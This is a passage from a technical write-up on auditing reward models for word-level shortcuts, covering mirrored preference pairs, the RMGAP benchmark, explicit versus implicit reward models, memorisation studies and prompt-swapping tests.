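The proof holds only if both comparisons are in the test set. If one is in the training set, a completion-only network can memorise that A beat B and then get the other comparison wrong, which pushes its accuracy below 50%. A model that takes both completions at once must also be given them in both orders, to cancel any position bias.

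Datasets often mix pairs of different kinds. Suppose that word counts rank 60% of the pairs with 90% accuracy, and the remaining 40% are mirrored. The overall accuracy is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.54 + 0.20 = 74%.

Readers can't detect this mixture from the 74% alone, because a dataset with noisier labels and no mirrored pairs could give the same figure. Reporting accuracy separately for each group makes the mixture visible. Even a perfect prompt-free scorer could reach only 80% on this data (0.6 + 0.2), while a model that used the prompt and got 90% on each group would reach 90% overall.

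A model that sees the prompt can also score 50% on mirrored pairs, either by ignoring the prompt or by guessing. These cases differ in the share of mirrored pairs that the model ranks correctly under both prompts, which is zero if it ignores the prompt and a quarter if it guesses. For a model with accuracy a, the share ranked correctly under both prompts minus the share ranked correctly under neither is always 2a − 1. An accuracy of 70% therefore means that the model ranked at least 40% of the mirrored pairs correctly under both prompts.

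*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of reward models that adapt to a user, reports a related measure called the flip rate. The researchers keep the prompt and both responses fixed but reverse the labels on the user's earlier choices, using only cases where the reversal should change which response is preferred. The flip rate is how often a model that was right before the reversal changes its prediction afterward. A model that ignored the earlier choices would have a flip rate of zero.

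The same design works with people. The auditor can take a sample of pairs, write a second prompt for each that should make the rejected completion the better one, and have annotators who don't know the intended answer choose between the completions. The new prompts have to be ones users might plausibly write. Otherwise almost any preference will reverse, since even an insulting reply is better if the user wants an example of one. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Few preferences between texts are basic, so an auditor should state the range of prompts over which a preference held.

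### Two collections of mirrored pairs

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 samples in which each prompt comes with two completions and two contexts that favour opposite completions. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The completion about vitamin C and the Canadian origins of Hawaiian pizza is preferred when the context is a criterion about nutritional facts and history, while the one about sales and supply chains is preferred when the criterion is about economic impact. In a second version of the dataset, the context describes the user's situation instead of giving a criterion.

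Because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the samples, people checked the labels in a blind test of 100 samples from each version. They agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for situations. The table also includes Preference Bench, an older dataset whose samples come with a criterion but aren't mirrored.

| Model | Mirrored, no context | Mirrored, criterion | Mirrored, situation | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, criterion |
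|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 91.3% | 91.9% |

UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary reward models, and Llama 3 is a general language model used as a judge. Mistral CARM is Mistral RM after further training that included mirrored pairs. Without the context, every model scores close to 50%. The scores would be exactly 50% if the test included both halves of every pair, so the small deviations suggest that the test used only one half of each.

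Models that scored 91% on Preference Bench get almost the same result without the criterion, so that score is hardly evidence that they use it. On the mirrored data, any accuracy above 50% has to come from the context.

A model that scores high on one kind of mirrored pair may not score high on other kinds. Pitis and colleagues also added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings to ordinary human preference data from Chatbot Arena. A model that followed this instruction should mostly disagree with the human labels. UltraRM still agreed with 71.9% of them, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. Mistral CARM agreed with 51.8%, despite scoring 98.5% on the mirrored criteria.

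Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, make mirrored preference pairs from a model's mistakes. Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in exactly two bullet points and the model writes a good answer with three. In the usual preference pair, a corrected answer is chosen and the three-point answer is rejected. They keep that pair and have a language model write a second prompt that the three-point answer satisfies, which makes it the better answer. They do this only for answers that are coherent, complete and true, because no sensible prompt would make a factual error the right answer.

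They trained a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model's implied score for a completion is how much more likely training has made that completion. After training on the usual pairs alone, the scores ranked 99.3% of 146 held-out mirrored pairs correctly under the original prompt but only 6.8% under the new one. The average is about 53%, close to what a scorer that ignored the prompt would get. Training had made the flawed answers less likely under nearly all prompts, including those for which they were right.

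Adding 282 reversed pairs to the 1,443 usual ones raised accuracy under the new prompts to 62.3%, and accuracy under the original prompts was 100%. The average margin under the new prompts was still close to zero, so the preference had only just begun to reverse. Faulty labels can't explain the 6.8%, because the majority of three annotators agreed with the reversed label on 99% of 200 held-out mirrored pairs, which included pairs from a second set built with a different language model. The annotators saw only the new prompt and the two answers in random order.

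### RMGAP

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is the largest comparison of reward models on this kind of data. Its benchmark extends mirrored pairs from two completions to four. It has 1,097 instances: 397 general chat, 253 writing, 225 reasoning and 222 safety. Each instance contains four responses to one original request, plus a set of new prompts that each call for a different one of those responses.

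Zhou and Li define style by formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each with five levels. They assign four styles to each request, requiring any two to differ by at least 8 levels in total, and have language models write the responses. Another model call compares the four responses and produces a prompt for each. In one instance about armed robbery, it pairs a terse, formal response with a request for a definition to use in legal documents, and a long, casual one with a request for a talk for teenagers at a community safety workshop. With two paraphrases of each prompt, there are 12 prompts per instance and 13,164 in total.

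To keep differences in quality from deciding the comparison, Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code responses for correctness and removed safety instances that contained refusals. Two language models rated the remaining material, and a third settled disagreements. Zhou and Li also inspected 20% of the instances by hand.

Their scoring rule counts a comparison as correct only if the intended response scores strictly higher, so ties count as wrong. Each pair of responses occurs in two comparisons for a given phrasing, once under each response's own prompt. A scorer that ignores the prompt gets one of the two right, or neither if the scores are equal, so its pairwise accuracy is at most 50%.

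Another measure is how often the intended response scores highest of the four. A scorer that ignores the prompt ranks the same response first under all four prompts, but that response is the intended one for only one of them, so the scorer can be right at most 25% of the time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method, using models from 2025 or earlier. The scalar models are reward models that output a number. The others are language models that rank all four responses together (listwise), rate one response from 1 to 10 (pointwise) or give the probability that a response is good (verifier), plus one model trained by DPO.

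| Model | Scoring method | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | listwise | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | listwise | 67.8% | 46.8% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | scalar | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | verifier | 67.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | scalar | 62.7% | 39.3% |
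| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | pointwise | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | pointwise | 30.0% | 9.6% |
| Any prompt-free scorer | – | at most 50% | at most 25% |

The best reward models clearly use the prompt. The top model's pairwise accuracy of 70% means, by the formula above, that it ranked at least about 40% of the mirrored comparisons correctly both ways. It still failed to find the intended response about half the time. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model does as well as a 235-billion-parameter model that ranks the responses.

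The pointwise figures are hard to compare with the others because ties count as wrong, and ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 are often equal. A judge that ignored the prompt and tied on 40% of the pairs would score (1 − 0.4) / 2 = 30%, the same as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If ties counted as half right, that judge would score 50%.

Zhou and Li also measure consistency, the share of cases in which a model ranks the four responses identically for all three phrasings of a prompt. Consistency was 58.0% for the best Skywork model and 16.3% for Qwen3-235B. The measure is useful only alongside accuracy, because a scorer that doesn't use the prompt would never change its ranking and so would reach 100%.

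These scores don't show how well the models understand the requests. Responses at the most verbose level average 1,117 tokens, about twice the 528 at the tersest level, so a simple rule that preferred short responses whenever the prompt mentioned brevity might beat 50%. None of the 24 scorers is a baseline of that kind. We also don't know how close to 100% a careful person would get. Zhou and Li suggest that the reasoning scores are lower because derivations and code leave less room for differences in style. If so, even a human reader may not be able to tell which response best fits some of those prompts.

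### Combining the results

The table below combines the ladder with the check in which human annotators judge the dataset's completions again under plausible new prompts. It covers only the preferences in the data. An auditor can separately test whether a particular trained reward model uses the prompt by swapping the prompts given to that model. "High" means close to the noise ceiling, and "gain" means a clear improvement over the predictor in the column to the left.

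| Word counts | Completion-only network | Prompt and completion | Human annotators | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No gain | No gain | Keep their preference under new prompts | The preference is token-expressible over these prompts. The weights and edited pairs can show whether it is a shortcut. |
| High | No gain | Little or no gain | Reverse their preference under new prompts | The preference is relational, but words happen to track it in this dataset. A reward model could learn either. |
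| Low | Gain | No gain | Keep their preference under new prompts | The preference depends on word order or coherence within the completion. |
| Low | No gain | Gain | Reverse their preference under new prompts | The preference is relational, and the data contains enough variety to show it. |
| Near 50% | No gain | No gain | Disagree with one another | The labels are mostly noise, or the prompts leave out the context that decides them. |
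| Near 50% | No gain | No gain | Agree with one another | There is a real preference that none of the predictors has learned. More data or a stronger network may reveal it. |

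## Why reward models learn word-level shortcuts

A reward model can use the prompt, but training doesn't force it to. Most pairs of completions occur under only one prompt, so the loss can fall even if the model ignores the prompt. The model also learns a common word cue more easily than a rare instruction, because the cue occurs in many pairs and most of them push its weight in the same direction.

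### The common cue comes first

In a hypothetical set of 100 training pairs, one completion in each pair contains the word "because" and the other doesn't. In 90 pairs, the prompt asks for an explanation and the chosen completion contains "because". In the other 10, the prompt asks for a one-word answer and the chosen completion is the one without "because".

Give the model two weights. The weight w counts towards any completion with "because", and v counts only if the prompt also asks for one word. The chosen completion then leads by w in the 90 pairs and by −(w + v) in the 10 exceptions. To rank every pair correctly, the model needs a positive w and a v negative enough to outweigh it. The average loss is

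0.9 log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(w + v)).

Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of η, each step changes the weights by

change in w = η [0.9 σ(−w) − 0.1 σ(w + v)],

change in v = −η × 0.1 σ(w + v).

If both weights start at zero and η is 1, the first step raises w by 0.40 and lowers v by only 0.05.

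| Step | w | v | Probability of the correct label, 90 pairs | Probability of the correct label, 10 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 60% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.74 | −0.68 | 85% | 26% |
| 20 | 2.15 | −1.40 | 90% | 32% |
| 40 | 2.54 | −2.58 | 93% | 51% |

The model ranks the 90 pairs correctly after one step but takes 40 steps to rank the exceptions correctly, and its loss on the exceptions rises before it falls. Pairwise accuracy stays at 90% from step 1 to step 39, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see no sign that the model was learning to use the prompt. With a smaller step size, the model would need more steps but would learn the pairs in the same order.

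Exceptions in real data are usually harder to learn than the ten in this example, which all share the weight v. If the ten came from different instructions, each with its own weight, the first step would move each weight by only 0.005. It would move the weight of a surname that occurs in just one of those pairs by the same amount. The model can therefore fit an exception by memorising an odd detail of the completion instead of learning what the instruction means.

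Once a reward model can use a cue to rank a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair also contributes little to further learning. Its gradient is scaled by σ(−lead), where the lead is the chosen completion's score minus the rejected one's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are tied and about 0.018 when the chosen completion leads by four points. Even if the prompt would also have explained the label, the pair then does little to train the model to use the prompt.

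### Explicit and implicit reward models

A reward model can learn a shortcut tied to particular tokens, such as "yes", or to a meaning that many tokens share, such as agreement. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that how the model computes its score affects which kind it learns. The paper compares two kinds of reward model that can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

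An **explicit reward model** is the kind described so far, with a linear layer on top of a language model. If h(x, y) is the final hidden state and u is the layer's list of weights, the score is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

An **implicit reward model** computes the score from the probability that the language model gives to the completion:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

This is the implied score in DPO, where π is the model being trained, π_ref is usually the model it started from, and β is a fixed positive number. A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so taking the logarithm makes the score a sum over tokens. The score therefore resembles a bag-of-words score, except that each token's contribution also depends on the prompt and the preceding text.

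Earlier studies had found that implicit models usually rank new completions less accurately. To find out why, the paper works out how one training step on a pair (x, y⁺, y⁻) changes the score of some other completion ȳ to a prompt x̄. The derivation keeps the hidden states fixed and trains only the last layer. For an explicit model the change is

η g × h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)], where g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)).

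Training on a preference pair raises the score of a new completion if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen completion's than with the rejected one's. The tokens affect the score only through the hidden states, so if "certainly" and "yes" have similar hidden states, training the model to prefer "yes" also raises the score of "certainly".

For an implicit model, the formula compares every token in the new completion with every token in the training pair. It multiplies the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens by a coefficient:

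(1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − (probability of the new token in the training token's place) − (probability of the training token in the new token's place) + (overlap of the two sets of probabilities).

The overlap is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of each token's probability in one place times its probability in the other.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and "perhaps" 0.1 in both places. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen completion has "yes", the coefficient for a new "yes" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. For a new "certainly", it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. The score for "certainly" tends to fall even though it means the same thing as "yes", because raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. The formula subtracts a similar sum for the rejected completion, so the scores of paraphrases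 of rejected answers can rise.

A theorem proves this contrast for a simple case in which every training completion is a single token, the hidden states stay fixed, and both kinds of model can fit the training data. With a small enough step size, both learn to rank every training pair correctly. But the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that never occurred as training completions. Its last layer has separate weights for each token, and training never changes the weights for unseen tokens, so any two unseen tokens get equal scores for the same prompt.

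The explicit model can do better, but only with suitable hidden states. Its weights converge to the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest margin, so it eventually ranks correctly any new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The theorem gives no guarantee if the language model's hidden states don't place "certainly" near "yes".

### "Yes" and "sure" against "no" and "never"

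To test the theory, the researchers used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four chosen answers that agree, all ending in "yes" or "sure" (such as "In my view, the answer is yes"), and four rejected answers that disagree, all ending in "no" or "never" (such as "My judgement: never"). They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, this time adjusting all the parameters. They then tested the reward models on answers with new wordings, which used "certainly" or "absolutely" to agree and "not really" or "nope" to disagree.

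| Answers | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 100% |
| New wording, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| New wording, test prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit models did far worse than guessing. Their ranking was almost perfectly reversed, which fits the negative coefficients in the theory. If they had learned nothing about the new words, they would have scored near chance. The result also held for other step sizes and values of β.

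The experiment doesn't test whether either kind of model used the prompt. The chosen response always agreed with the statement in the prompt, so a model could rank every pair correctly from the responses alone. The explicit models learned a shortcut based on meaning and the implicit models learned one based on tokens, but both shortcuts could be independent of the prompt.

### Results on ordinary preference data

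The researchers also trained both kinds of model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on 200 held-out pairs, on versions of those pairs that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, and on mathematics and code. The figures are averages over the six models and three training runs.

| Test set | Explicit model | Implicit model |
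|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models are more accurate on all four UltraFeedback test sets. The paper attributes this to the implicit models' reliance on tokens, and argues that even the ordinary test set has the same kind of content as the training data in different words. The paraphrase results alone don't show this, though it may be right. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7. Translation into French lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3.0. The implicit models started closer to 50%, so their accuracy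 had less room to fall and the drops are hard to compare. Still, the evidence is less clear than in the yes-and-no experiment.

Faulty paraphrases probably don't explain the gap. The researchers checked 40 by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning.

The explicit and implicit models differed more sharply after training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. Both kinds scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics problems the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The researchers treat the switch to RewardBench as a change of wording within the same subject, though the datasets may also differ in other ways.

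Implicit models still do better on some tasks. After training on UltraFeedback, they led by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 8 on code, so reliance on tokens can't be the only difference that matters. The paper leaves open why they led.

In the RMGAP results, the Tulu 3 explicit reward model also did better than the Tulu 3 DPO model, but the two may differ in other ways besides how they compute the score.

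### Other explanations for the gap

One competing explanation is that an implicit model, whose score is based on the probability of generating a completion, might have to learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that this isn't necessary. To score every correct answer δ points above every incorrect one, it is enough to multiply the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β) and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. If the correct answers start with a combined probability of one in a trillion and δ/β is 5, that probability rises at most 148-fold, so the model would almost never write a correct answer even though it would recognise them reliably.

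The researchers confirmed this on a graph problem in which models had to tell whether a list of ten vertices forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but they did not generate a correct route for any of the graphs.

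Another possibility is that the hidden states in the middle of a completion mislead an implicit model, since it uses them and an explicit model uses only the last one. To test this, the researchers trained explicit models on the average of all the hidden states. They also trained implicit models without π_ref, in case dividing by it caused the problem. The gap remained in both cases, though they ran these checks on only one language model.

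Results from a third kind of reward model support the token-based explanation. These models score a completion by the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the completion is good. This score is also a token probability, but the token is always the same, so the completion's words affect it mostly through the hidden state. On the paraphrased and translated UltraFeedback pairs, these models averaged 66.6%, about the same as the explicit models (66.5%) and better than the implicit ones (60.2%).

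### What reward models memorise

If reward models learn common cues as a default and fit the exceptions one by one, they should do much better on an exception they have trained on than on a similar one they haven't. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this difference for explicit reward models trained on human preferences. They call it counterfactual memorisation:

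CM = E[p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) | pair in the training data] − E[p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) | pair not in the training data].

Each expectation is an average over many trained models. If models trained on a pair give the correct label an average probability of 0.90, and models trained without the pair give it 0.30, CM is 0.60. A pair with values of 0.95 and 0.90 has a CM of 0.05, because the models could mostly rank it correctly without training on it.

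The study used two datasets in which people rated replies in their own conversations with chat models. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users, with replies from 21 models. The part of COMMUNITY used in the study has 137,000 pairs from 770 users, with all replies from one model. For each dataset, the study trained the same reward model on 25 subsets, with each pair included in 20 and left out of 5. Each subset contained either all of a user's pairs or none of them, so the models couldn't learn a held-out user's tastes.

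To find out which pairs the models memorised, the researchers measured 84 features of each reply, including its length, emotional tone and politeness, and whether it complied with the request. A small neural network then predicted each pair's values from the differences between the two replies, information about the user and, in PRISM, which model wrote each reply. R² is the share of the variation in those values that the predictions explain.

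| Predicted quantity | R², PRISM | R², COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label, pair seen in training | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the correct label, pair not seen | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The network's inputs therefore explain about half of the variation in how well the PRISM models rank a new pair. The next table shows the average size of each group's contribution to the PRISM predictions.

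| Group of features | Pair seen in training | Pair not seen | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each reply | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred the chosen reply | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The identity of the chat model that wrote a reply mattered most in PRISM. The reward models' average scores for the 21 chat models closely followed users' ratings of them. When a usually less popular model had won, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs but only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on. They seem to have learned a default ranking of the chat models and memorised exceptions to it. That ranking may be partly deserved, since some chat models do write better replies, but it doesn't help when the weaker model gives the better answer.

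Length follows the same pattern, contributing more than twice as much to the predictions for unseen PRISM pairs as for seen ones, and about twice as much in COMMUNITY. The reward models tended to rank an unseen pair correctly when the chosen reply was longer or more complex, but often needed to have trained on the pair when the chosen reply was shorter or simpler.

A separate analysis of hidden states used a sparse autoencoder, a method for finding recurring features in a network's internal numbers. Among the PRISM pairs with the highest memorisation, the chosen replies were often brief and sometimes only one word long. These pairs resemble the ten exceptions in the "because" example, although the analysis doesn't show whether the prompts had asked for short answers.

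Pairs were easier for the models to rank when the chosen reply complied with the request, whether or not the models had trained on those pairs. The models did substantially worse when the chosen reply was a refusal. In PRISM, chosen replies with disclaimers or comments about being an AI also had high memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models readily learn to reward compliance but have to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal. The COMMUNITY replies rarely differed in whether they complied, so that dataset provides little evidence about this effect.

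Their result on **easy pairs** is more surprising. A strong user preference predicted good performance on seen pairs but contributed much less to the predictions for unseen ones, although one might expect a model to learn obvious preferences as general rules and memorise only the close calls. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the models lower the loss by increasing the score gap on pairs they already rank correctly by a comfortable margin.

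The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fully explain this. Widening the preferred response's lead from two points to four lowers a pair's loss by only 0.11, while bringing that response from two points behind to a tie lowers it by 1.43. In PRISM, the training loss also included the strength of the user's preference, which may have contributed, but COMMUNITY showed a similar pattern without that term. Close calls may also be harder to fit because users disagree about them, and similar pairs then push the weights in opposite directions.

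The COMMUNITY models had another unwanted source of memorisation. They did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. These users' topics and English proficiency were similar to everyone else's, and the models received no information about who the users were. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the models learned something about the group from its prompts and choices.

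All these results are associations, because the researchers didn't edit the replies or remove the prompts. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here about 2% of the total. Earlier work suggests that this method memorises less than full training. Each pair's unseen value is noisy because it is an average over only five models.

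A reduced rerun on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated values and nearly the same ranking of features by importance. However, it held out each pair only twice, and Verhoeven and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters.

They also trained for three passes over the data, more than was best for accuracy, to make memorisation visible. Between the first and third passes, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. More training eventually fixed the exceptions in the "because" example, but here it made the models slightly worse on new pairs, as one would expect if they were memorising exceptions instead of learning the rules behind them.

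### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's word preferences may come more from its base model, the language model it starts from, than from the preference pairs. In an explicit reward model, the hidden states determine how much a preference learned from one completion affects the scores of others. Most of the structure in those hidden states comes from the base model's earlier training.

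The formula for explicit models also shows why they learn strongly represented features faster. Suppose a cue adds an amount s to one entry of the hidden state. A training step changes that entry's weight in proportion to s, and computing the score multiplies that change by s again, so the effect on the score is proportional to s². Doubling s makes the model learn the cue four times as fast at first.

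This could explain why reward models favoured jargon so strongly when the Skywork data favoured it so little. In pairs where only one response used jargon, that response won 8.8 more times than it lost per 100 pairs. The difference for structure was 31. If the base model represented jargon twice as strongly as structure, jargon's effective push would be 4 × 8.8, or about 35, slightly more than structure's 31. The factor of two is invented, and that study didn't measure it, but the example shows how a small imbalance in the data could produce a large preference.

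There is better evidence that reward models inherit abilities from their base models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models on two collections of preference data. On mathematics, the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, did better than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tulu models.

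Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu 3 8B models come from the same original Llama model but went through different instruction training. Reward models built on them had different strengths, and Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities from instruction training seem to carry over to the reward model.

They found another effect of lineage when they used 17 reward models to train a Tulu 3 policy. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. Reward models from the Tulu line with at least moderate benchmark scores raised that average to about 60, with little difference between them. Reward models built on Llama Instruct did much worse, even those with top benchmark scores, and often didn't improve the policy at all. Two reward models with similar accuracy can therefore have quite different effects in training, depending on which models they were built from.

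These experiments measured accuracy and the policy's test results, so they don't show that any particular word preference came from a base model. A more direct test would be to train reward models from several base models on the same pairs, repeat the training several times for each, and compare how the reward models score completions that differ in a single word. If the preference for that word varied more between base models than between runs of the same one, the pairs alone couldn't explain the preference.

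## Checking a trained reward model for shortcuts

A reward model's word preferences can be weaker or stronger than those in its training data, so the auditor has to test the trained model as well as the dataset. The easiest check reuses scores the auditor already has. Replacing prompts requires more scoring, and editing completions also requires some writing and human judgement. Inspecting internal features requires the model's weights and much more compute.

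### Comparing the reward model with the word-count classifier

When the reward model and the word-count classifier score the same held-out pairs, each pair has two gaps, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) from the reward model and w · d from the classifier. The gaps are on different scales, so a rank correlation is a natural way to compare them.

The chosen completion should come first in every pair. If the order were random, any two predictors that are usually right would have correlated gaps, since both gaps tend to be positive when the chosen completion comes first and negative when it comes second. With a fixed order, a correlation means that the reward model tends to score the chosen completion further above the rejected one in pairs where the word counts more strongly predict the choice.

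The auditor can also compare the reward model's accuracy on pairs the classifier gets right and on pairs it gets wrong. Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of pairs, and the reward model ranks 80% of those correctly but only 55% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 70%,

which hides a difference of 25 points between the groups. If the two made their errors independently, the reward model would score 70% on both.

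Some of that difference may come from mislabelled pairs. These are more common among the pairs the classifier gets wrong, and a good reward model will also disagree with their labels. Having people relabel a sample from each group shows how large this effect is.

The correlation can be high even if the reward model doesn't rely on the words themselves. For example, the model may reward clear instructions, which often contain "steps". The correlation can also be low when the model does use shortcuts, because the classifier has only learned the cues in its own training pairs. It can't detect a word preference that the reward model inherited from its base model.

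### Swapping the prompt

To test the prompt's influence, an auditor can keep a pair of completions, replace their prompt with prompts from other records, and score the pair again each time. Mao and colleagues did this with QRM-Llama3-8B on two of its training datasets. With random prompts, the gaps between the two completions' scores still centred on their original values. The paper shows this in a plot but gives no summary number.

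An auditor can summarise such a result by dividing the average gap under the replacement prompts by the original average gap. If the gap falls from 3.0 points to 2.7, 90% of it remains. How much should remain depends on the kind of pair, so it is best to calculate the share separately for each kind. A courteous reply should keep most of its lead over an insulting one, but the first goldfish poem should lose much of its lead when the prompt no longer mentions the letter g.

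Even if the gap stays the same without the original prompts, that doesn't prove the model ignores prompts, because a completion can reveal its prompt. A model that can recognise a soup recipe without its prompt might still score the recipe differently when the prompt asks for soup without onions.

Pairing completions with random prompts also creates inputs unlike most of the training data. Developers rarely train a reward model on a tax question followed by two soup recipes, so its scores for such an input may be weak evidence of how it scores ordinary ones. If the gap disappears, the model may be giving every off-topic completion a similar low score, which requires only a rough match between prompt and completion topics.

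Replacement prompts that are closer to the original make the test more informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list several examples in their study of how scores compare across prompts. They use these with single responses, but an auditor can also use them to test score gaps.

| Replacement prompt | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Three rewordings of the original | How much the gap changes when the request doesn't |
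| One generic instruction for all responses | What the model infers from the completions alone |
| Four random prompts | Sensitivity to an unrelated request |
| Four random prompts within 10% of the original's length | The same, with prompt length held roughly constant |
| The four nearest prompts, by wording or by meaning | Sensitivity to differences within a topic |
| Three related prompts that ask for something else | Sensitivity to what the user actually wants |

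The rewordings provide a baseline. If they change the gap by 0.4 points on average, a change of 0.5 under a related prompt means little. Mirrored pairs and benchmarks such as Zhou and Li's RMGAP have the advantage of a known correct ranking, which none of these replacements has.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Mao and colleagues also use prompt swapping to estimate how much of each gap depends on the prompt. They write the score as a prompt-related part plus a prompt-free part:

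r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

For a pair of completions, the gap then splits the same way, Δr(x) = Δr₁(x) + Δr₂. This equation has infinitely many solutions, because any constant can move from one part to the other. To choose one, they require the prompt-related part to favour neither completion on average across prompts:

E[σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂)] = ½.

The average E is over prompts that could have led to these two completions.

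Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory. Each part of the gap implies a random preference label. The prompt-related label should carry no information about the preference that remains after averaging over prompts, and the prompt-free label should carry no more information than that average preference provides. Labels that never vary would meet both requirements but be useless, so they also require the prompt-related label to be as unpredictable as possible. They prove that a split satisfying the equation above is optimal.

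The left side of the equation falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search can find the solution. Suppose a model's scores range from −5 to 5, and the chosen completion outscores the rejected one by 4 points under its own prompt and by 2, 2 and 1 under three others, all weighted equally. The solution must lie between −10 and 10, and each step tries the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Trial value of Δr₂ | Average of σ(gap − trial value) | Next trial |
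|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | higher |
| 5 | 0.10 | lower |
| 2.5 | 0.44 | lower |
| 1.25 | 0.68 | higher |
| 1.875 | 0.56 | higher |
| 2.1875 | 0.50 | stop |

The prompt-free gap is about 2.19 points, so the original prompt accounts for the remaining 4 − 2.19 = 1.81. By this measure, slightly more than half of the lead doesn't depend on the prompt.

The plain average of the four gaps, 2.25, is almost the same. The two methods can give different results when a few gaps are extreme. In an example from the paper, completion A scores a million points under 0.1% of prompts and 0 under the rest, while B scores 0 under those prompts and 1 under the rest. A's average score is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B scores higher under 99.9% of prompts. The condition gives a prompt-free gap of about one point in B's favour, because σ limits how much any one prompt can affect the result.

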